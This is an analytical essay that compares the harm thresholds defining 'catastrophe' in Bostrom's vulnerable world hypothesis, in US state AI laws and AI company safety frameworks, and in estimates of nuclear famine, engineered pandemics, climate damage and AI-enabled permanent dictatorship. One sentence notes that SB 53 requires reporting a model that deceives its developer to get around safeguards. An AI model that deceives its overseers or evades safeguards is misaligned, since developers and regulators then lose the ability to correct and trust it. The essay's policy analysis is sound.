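The rule makes the law a poor fit for some of the dangers that worry Bostrom, who adds up harm from many separate acts. In his "worse global warming" scenario, for example, each act does only slight damage. The rule makes little difference to his "easy nukes" scenario, since even one bomb in a city would kill far more than 50 people.

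### What the companies use

The main AI developers also have safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and the precautions they take. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

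OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to comply with the law. It also uses the phrase "severe harm", but its definition includes more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the company's two thresholds for people differ by a factor of at least 40. Its thresholds for money differ by a factor of at least 200. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

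Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejects the statutory definition for its own planning. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy is more specific about new chemical and biological weapons, where the concern is events at least as bad as Covid-19. The company deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework.

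Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) has one tier for "significant" risks and another for "severe" risks. Its thresholds describe what a model can do. For severe harm, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause it and the minimum capabilities the model would need. Capabilities are easier to test before release than a death toll, but someone still has to decide which harms are severe.

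Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used another cutoff in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, testing whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with at least 100 casualties.

### Why the thresholds are so far apart

The table compares each number of people with Bostrom's figure of 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.25 billion people. It uses 3,000 for "thousands" and 15 million for deaths from Covid-19. Bostrom's figure counts only deaths, while the legal thresholds and OpenAI's also include injuries.

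| Threshold | People | How many times smaller than Bostrom's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | 25 million |
| New York before the amendment | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | 12 million |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | 400,000 |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | Comparable to Covid-19 | 80 |

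The gap is smaller for money. Bostrom's economic benchmark is about $600 trillion, or 600,000 times the states' $1 billion. The two ratios differ because the states' thresholds put a much higher dollar value on each death, at $20 million, than the roughly $480,000 implied by Bostrom's benchmarks. The states' figure is closer to the $10 million or more that US agencies use to value a life, although the laws count a serious injury the same as a death.

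The laws also require much less certainty. Bostrom's hypothesis is about technologies that make devastation extremely likely, while a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only has to be foreseeable and material.

Most of the difference makes sense because a threshold should be higher when the remedy it triggers is more burdensome. Bostrom asks when a danger would justify worldwide surveillance or global government. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also submit risk summaries to the state for models they use internally. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents.

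The fines are for breaking these rules, not for causing harm. A developer whose model contributed to 1,000 deaths would owe nothing under SB 53 if it had followed its framework, made no misleading statements and reported the incident on time. (It might still be liable under other laws.)

Suppose complying with the law costs a developer $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The law is worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than $1 billion. This matches the statutory figure only by coincidence, because both inputs are made up. If publishing documents lowers the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the break-even loss is $10 billion.

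OpenAI's higher bar fits the same pattern, because its framework can require expensive safeguards. Constantin estimates that the company's new monitoring takes about 20 per cent of computing power. That would be a lot to spend to prevent a $1 billion loss, but not to prevent a loss of several hundred billion dollars.

### How lawmakers chose the numbers

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives reasons for the listed causes, but in discussing the definition it does not explain why the cutoffs are 50 people and $1 billion. The $1 billion figure is close to the $1.4 billion at which an event starts to count as loss of control on the Apollo Research scale, but the committee does not connect the two.

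The harm thresholds do not seem to have been the main point of dispute. To meet objections, the bill's supporters dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also added the exclusions for public information and share prices. None of the concessions the committee lists changed the 50-person or $1 billion threshold.

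New York got its current figure through a political bargain. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent, from $10 million and $30 million. The deal halved the threshold for victims but mostly weakened the law, which suggests that nobody had reconsidered how many victims make a catastrophe.

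### Too low or too high?

OpenAI says it prefers a higher bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. A company that treats a $1.1 billion theft and a pandemic alike may spend too much effort on the theft. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by letting developers set several tiers of thresholds in their frameworks.

A low threshold also helps when nobody can predict how many people a disaster would kill. A test might show that a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, but not whether an outbreak would kill 60 people or 60 million. With a threshold of 50 deaths, the developer has to address the danger in either case.

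One could instead object that the bar is too high or the definition too narrow. In its survey of AI risks, the California committee lists deepfakes, biased decisions, invasions of privacy and lost jobs, and says all of them have already had real effects. SB 53 treats none of these as catastrophic. The best reply is that they need different remedies, and that other laws can deal with them.

A more serious worry is that regulators might learn of a danger only after 50 people have been hurt. SB 53 guards against this by requiring developers to report some much smaller events. A developer must report even a single injury caused by the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) or by loss of control over the model. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around safeguards, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed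 to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But if a model helped someone carry out a chemical attack that injured 40 people, with no theft, deception or loss of control, the developer might not have to report it.

California has no regular process for reconsidering the harm threshold. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. The $1 billion is not indexed to inflation, so at 3 per cent a year its real value would halve in about 23 years. Agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their state's law in their regular reports, which are due from 2028 and 2029.

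## Which technologies count as black balls under each threshold

A technology can fall short of being a black ball because the harm it causes is too small or too unlikely. The table below varies only the severity cutoff. At each cutoff, a technology counts as a black ball only if harm on that scale is extremely likely in the semi-anarchic default condition, as Bostrom requires.

Three of the six technologies are Bostrom's thought experiments. One is "easy nukes", and the other two would let a five-person team spend a year making either a small nuclear bomb ("moderately easy nukes") or a pathogen that can kill billions ("moderately easy bio-doom"). The last of the six is AI that lets a dictator hold power permanently. It belongs on the list because Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include institutional designs and ideologies.

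The 50-person column uses the number from the AI laws without their other conditions. The existential column requires the loss of more than half of the future's expected value.

| Technology | 50 people in one incident | 10% killed within five years | 15% killed, or half of output lost for over a decade | Existential catastrophe | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing nuclear arsenals | Passes | Fails on probability | Fails on probability | Fails on probability | Famine could kill billions, but war is not the default |
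| Easy nukes | Passes | Unclear | Passes | Unclear | Hundreds of cities destroyed and many others abandoned |
| Moderately easy nukes | Passes | Fails on severity | Fails on severity | Fails on severity | Too few bombs, each too small |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Passes | Passes | Passes | Unclear | One release is enough |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | Passes, if a heatwave is an incident | Fails on severity | Probably fails on severity | Probably fails on severity | Harm is nearly certain but spread over decades |
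| AI that enables a permanent dictatorship | Depends on how the ruler takes power | Probably fails on severity | Severe enough only if tyranny is "at least as bad"; probability unknown | Severe enough; probability unknown | Few deaths, but a lasting loss |

The lowest cutoff is too low to distinguish black balls from ordinary technologies. Nuclear weapons met it in 1945, but so do passenger aircraft and ferries, since some crash or sink with more than 50 people on board. The Pentagon's percentages are omitted because they apply to one country at a time.

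### Existing arsenals and nuclear famine

Whether a nuclear war could kill 15 per cent of humanity depends mostly on its effect on harvests. A nuclear winter could last for years, but only if enough soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere, where rain would not wash it out. The review *Extinction of the human species* cites estimates by Xia and colleagues (2022) that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States.

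Xia and colleagues modelled six amounts of soot. The table shows the share of the 6.7 billion people in their model who would have no food by the end of the second year. The first five rows cover wars between India and Pakistan. The last covers a war in which the United States, Russia, China and several US allies are hit.

| Weapons used | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food | Share without food | Cutoffs passed |
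| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% | Neither |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% | 10% only |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% | Both |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% | Both |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% | Both |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% | Both |

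Direct deaths never reach a tenth of humanity. In the second row, direct and famine deaths together come to about 14.6 per cent, just short of Bostrom's benchmark.

These figures assume that countries stop trading food, that each country distributes its own food to keep as many people alive as possible, and that people eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. If people ate all of that grain, wasted no food at home and shared food equally around the world, there would be enough for everyone even after the 500-weapon war. The same war, with the same weather, could therefore starve anywhere from nobody to more than a third of humanity, depending on how governments behaved. Both equal sharing across the world and a complete end to trade seem very unlikely after a nuclear war.

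Scientists also disagree about the soot. The same review reports that Reisner and colleagues expect fires to produce less of it and spread it less widely, with milder effects. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), studies largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether it would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have tended to predict severe cooling, while those at the US laboratories that design nuclear weapons have tended to doubt it. Ross thinks the institutions' interests have shaped these judgements. That is a reason to want independent checks on the models, but it doesn't settle which side is right.

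The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress commissioned, doesn't settle the matter either, because the committee did no modelling of its own and did not link particular wars to particular outcomes. It stressed that uncertainty builds up at every step, from the choice of targets to the fires, climate, crops and society's response. The largest of its four proposed scenarios uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the last row of the table. The committee considers a country more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it.

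CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, says estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range "from none to Earth's population". Toon, who worked on the 2022 famine study, thinks blast could kill hundreds of millions of people, and environmental change and social breakdown up to ten times as many. A United Nations panel expects to report on the question in 2027.

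A war might also meet the economic benchmark without causing a severe famine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could bring down water and power systems and cause economic shocks far from the explosions. It is hard to say whether world output would halve, let alone stay that low for a decade.

### Why the arsenals are still gray

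Bostrom calls nuclear weapons a gray ball because he thinks devastation was not the default outcome, not because of this uncertainty. He believes that the Cold War arsenals, which peaked at about 70,000 warheads, were more than enough to devastate civilization.

Scholars dispute how close the superpowers came to nuclear war. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that they had less than an even chance of avoiding it. President Kennedy put the risk of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability of war was always very low.

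Even the highest of these figures is some way short of "extremely likely". For a nuclear war to be 95 per cent likely within a century, the risk would have to be about 3 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one between the first Soviet test in 1949 and 2026 would have been only about 10 per cent. The absence of a nuclear war in that period is therefore some evidence that the risk has been lower. A nuclear war might also be too small to devastate civilization.

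The classification of nuclear weapons could change even if no one builds a new bomb. Bostrom notes that advances in remote sensing, data processing, AI and drones threaten to undermine deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals. If an attacker could reliably find every submarine and mobile missile, it could use today's warheads in a "safe first strike", which he counts as a civilizational vulnerability.

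### Home-made bombs and pathogens

For weapons that many people can make, severity and probability are hard to separate, because the death toll depends on how many people use them. Suppose one person in a million wants to destroy civilization, and these 8,300 people form 1,660 teams of five to make moderately easy nukes. If every team finished one bomb a year and killed 50,000 people with it, 83 million people, or 1 per cent of humanity, would die each year. The total would reach 5 per cent in five years and 15 per cent in fifteen.

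But the teams would have to find their members without alerting the police and stay free for fifteen years. If only one team in ten succeeded each year, it would take 150 years to kill 15 per cent of humanity. This supports Bostrom's view that the technology "might not quite" amount to a civilizational vulnerability, but also shows that his verdict depends on a guess about policing.

Easy nukes meet Bostrom's definition, though perhaps because of the economic damage rather than the deaths. Killing 15 per cent of humanity would take about 1,250 bombs if each killed a million people, and he expects only that hundreds of individuals would each destroy at least one city. The economic benchmark is easier to meet. Even in the more optimistic version of his scenario, people abandon the cities and give up electricity and glass, and it is hard to imagine world output staying above half its old level.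 A forecaster who counted only deaths within five years might have to record this outcome as falling short of the threshold.

With moderately easy bio-doom, a single successful attack is enough to cause devastation. If ten groups tried each year and each had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, there would be a 96 per cent chance of at least one success within three years. Bostrom cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda as groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. A pathogen that killed two billion people would be well above both the 10 and 15 per cent thresholds.

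Whether easy nukes or bio-doom would cause an existential catastrophe depends on recovery, which would be harder if survivors kept the dangerous knowledge.

### Greenhouse gases

Unlike nuclear arsenals, greenhouse gas emissions are already causing harm, and the uncertainty is whether that harm will ever be large enough to meet a given threshold.

The Lancet's *Climate change inaction being paid for in millions of lives every year* (2025) reports 546,000 heat-related deaths a year, and links wildfire smoke to a record 154,000 deaths in 2024. At this rate, heat would kill about 5.5 million people in ten years, or 0.07 per cent of humanity. Killing 15 per cent in a decade would take about 125 million heat deaths a year, more than 200 times the current number. The current figure is an imperfect measure of the harm from emissions because it includes people whom heat would have killed without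 any warming, and leaves out deaths from floods, hunger and disease.

Bostrom evidently does not expect real warming to be bad enough to count as a black ball, since his example assumes a far hotter planet. He adds that warming might threaten civilization only if geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) would also fail.

It is less clear whether emissions meet the economic benchmark. In a 2024 working paper, the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that warming of 3 degrees by 2100 would leave output more than 50 per cent lower than it would be without the warming. Most earlier estimates of the damage were far smaller. Suppose Bilal and Känzig are right, and that output would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year for 75 years. It would have reached 4.4 times its present level, and half of that is still more than twice what the world produces now. Emissions would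 then meet the benchmark if the loss is measured against trend, but not if it is measured against the previous peak.

### AI and permanent dictatorship

A ruler could take over the world while killing very few people. Bostrom considers a related case in which AI makes mass killing easier for governments. Today, a ruler who killed much of the population would probably provoke a revolt and wreck the economy. A centralized AI police force could suppress the revolt, and robots could replace the workers. But Bostrom adds that the same technology would weaken the motive. The police force would keep the ruler in power without any killing, and automation could make society so rich that a small share of its income would give everyone a high standard of living.

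The most secure dictatorship might have a low death toll and a growing economy. It would then meet neither of Bostrom's benchmarks, and would count as devastation only if someone judged it "at least as bad" as one of them. It fits the definition of an existential catastrophe much better, since a regime with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow can destroy 99 per cent of the future's expected value.

Nobody knows the probability that AI will lead to a permanent dictatorship, so the table leaves it open. AI could make a dictatorship permanent, but that does not mean a dictatorship is the default, because someone must first gain control of the system and keep rivals from building their own.

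This case also affects the choice of remedy for the others. Bostrom suggests a government might build a mass surveillance system and keep it on standby, and accepts that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". Safeguards might help, such as requiring permission from several independent bodies before the system can operate. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times could lower the risk of tyranny by pre-empting a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. People who define devastation by deaths alone will count the lives that surveillance saves from bio-doom, but may leave out the tyranny.

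### A hundred attacks a year

The window for counting deaths can matter as much as the percentage. Suppose a new technology leads to 100 attacks every year, each killing one million people. With a population of 8.3 billion, and ignoring births and other deaths, the totals are as follows.

| Period | Deaths | Share of humanity | Passes 10%? | Passes 15%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attack | 1 million | 0.01% | No | No |
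| One year | 100 million | 1.2% | No | No |
| Five years | 500 million | 6% | No | No |
| Ten years | 1 billion | 12% | Yes | No |
| Thirteen years | 1.3 billion | 16% | Yes | Yes |

A cutoff with a time window sets a minimum average rate of killing. Ten per cent in five years is 2 per cent a year, and 10 per cent in ten years is 1 per cent a year. The attacks kill 1.2 per cent a year, so they meet the ten-year cutoff but not the five-year one. Under the forecasting tournament's five-year window, they would not count as a catastrophe however long they continued.

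Since Bostrom sets no period for deaths and adds up separate incidents, the attacks would pass his benchmark in the thirteenth year.

With a longer window, though, anyone classifying the technology at the start has to predict whether the attacks will continue. If an effective defence arrived after eight years, the total would stop at 9.6 per cent and the technology would not count as a black ball at either cutoff. A five-year window requires less guesswork, which is more useful in a forecasting tournament than in deciding whether a slow disaster is worth preventing.

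### How much it matters whether the cutoff is 10 or 15 per cent

Raising the cutoff from 10 to 15 per cent hardly changes the risk of devastation from some technologies but removes it entirely for others, depending on how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as its size increases.

Researchers often describe wars and epidemics with a power law, in which the chance that an event kills more than a share x of humanity falls in proportion to x^(−a). A small a means that very large disasters are not much rarer than large ones. Raising the cutoff from 10 to 15 per cent then multiplies the chance by

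(15 ÷ 10)^(−a).

The formula cannot hold for the largest disasters, because no disaster can kill more than everyone. With a at 0.5, it implies that 32 per cent of disasters that kill a tenth of humanity would go on to kill everyone. The last column of the table corrects for this by adjusting the curve so that the chance falls to zero at 100 per cent.

| a | Chance multiplied by | With the curve bent to zero at 100% |
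| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

If the chance of passing 10 per cent is 4 per cent, for example, the simple formula gives a 3.3, 2.7 or 1.8 per cent chance of passing 15 per cent.

Studies of past disasters suggest values of a near the top of the table. Aaron Clauset (2018) examined wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found a pattern equivalent to an a of about 0.5. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics over some 2,500 years and estimated a value below 1. With these values, raising the threshold from 10 to 15 per cent lowers the probability by at most a third, or slightly more with the bent curve. Forecasters' estimates differ from one another by much more than that.

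I would not lean on them heavily for new technologies.

Clauset counted only battle deaths, and the largest war in his data, the Second World War, caused about 17 million of them, less than 1 per cent of humanity. Applying his exponent to a death toll of 10 or 15 per cent means extrapolating far beyond his data. Neither study provides much evidence about a pathogen designed to spread.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI more likely to cause extinction. Fitting a power law to their two median forecasts for each technology gives an exponent a of about 1.7 for nuclear weapons and 0.75 for AI, with the two equally likely to kill about 19 per cent of humanity. If the power law holds, nuclear weapons would still rank first at a threshold of 15 per cent.

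If there is a hard upper limit on how many people a technology can kill, a small change in the threshold can determine whether it counts as a black ball. Suppose a weapon has a 30 per cent chance of killing 12 per cent of humanity and cannot kill more. It has a 30 per cent chance of passing a 10 per cent threshold and no chance of passing a 15 per cent one. Nuclear arsenals might have such a limit if little soot reaches the stratosphere. Direct deaths in the largest war that Xia and colleagues considered were about 5 per cent of humanity, so without a famine or a wider breakdown of society, the arsenals would not reach either threshold.

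### The case against sharp cutoffs

Any sharp cutoff gives opposite labels to harms that are nearly the same. The war with 250 small weapons leaves 14 per cent of people without food, so it falls below a threshold that a war killing 15 per cent would meet. That one-point difference would not change how anyone prepared for either war.

Cutoffs also leave out information that a measure of expected harm would include. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 per cent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, which comes to at least 33 million expected deaths. If heat keeps killing 546,000 people a year until then, it will kill about 40 million. Neither counts as a black ball at the 15 per cent threshold, nuclear weapons because the probability is too low and heat because the death toll is too small, and the labels don't show that these two rough totals are similar.

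Expected harm also has a limitation, since it can be the same for a small chance of a vast disaster as for a steady loss. People can adapt to yearly heat deaths with better housing and warnings, but a society that loses 830 million people at once may not be able to adapt. Someone who cares about collapse needs to know the whole range of possible death tolls and how likely each is.

The Lancet Commission on 21st-century threats to health uses a graded measure of harm. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that the commission's 37 experts compared 17 threats by the disability-adjusted life years each would cause between 2025 and 2100. This unit adds years lost to early death and years lost to illness or disability, so it captures some of the harm that a death toll misses. Nuclear war and the malicious use of AI ranked highest among the threats,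 which also included tobacco and obesity.

Even this approach involves a cutoff. According to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast with the commission's co-chair, the main threats are each forecast to cause the loss of more than a billion life years over 75 years. If an average death takes away 40 years of life, that equals 25 million deaths, or 0.3 per cent of humanity. The cutoff is less of a problem here because it determines only which threats are listed, and readers can still see how much they differ in severity. But a graded scale still misses harms outside the quantity it measures, so a permanent dictatorship that kept its subjects healthy would score zero for life years lost.

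### The case for a fixed line

Defenders of cutoffs can answer that some decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether a developer has to report an incident or whether a country joins a world government.

This argument is weaker than it appears for the technologies in the table, because many remedies come in degrees. Bostrom suggests countering bio-doom with background checks for laboratory staff, closer tracking of materials, and DNA synthesis by a few monitored providers. He also mentions that a state could bar weakly suspected people from dangerous equipment instead of locking them up, or require only people on a watch list to wear surveillance tags. Each remedy has its own break-even point, so a single cutoff would be too high for background checks or too low for universal surveillance.

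Forecasting is a better reason to use cutoffs, because forecasters need questions that someone can eventually settle. "Will nuclear weapons devastate civilization?" needs a cutoff to meet that standard, such as the deaths of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Forecasters can also use several cutoffs, as the 2008 Oxford survey did with three, and the answers together give most of the information that a graded measure would. Cutoffs don't help much with a permanent dictatorship, because nobody could confirm that the regime was permanent while it lasted.

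A fixed line can also stop people from changing the definition when it suits them. Suppose a government already wants universal surveillance, and a moderately easy nuke then kills 50,000 people. Officials would be tempted to call the technology a threat to civilization. With the cutoff at 15 per cent of humanity, critics could reply that the attack killed 0.0006 per cent, and that the government must show why about 25,000 more such attacks are likely.

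That protection works only if the rest of the definition is also fixed. Officials who could not change the 15 per cent figure could still choose a longer time window, which is enough to make the hundred attacks a year count as devastation. They could also measure climate damage against an optimistic growth trend, or declare a smaller disaster "at least as bad" as the benchmarks.
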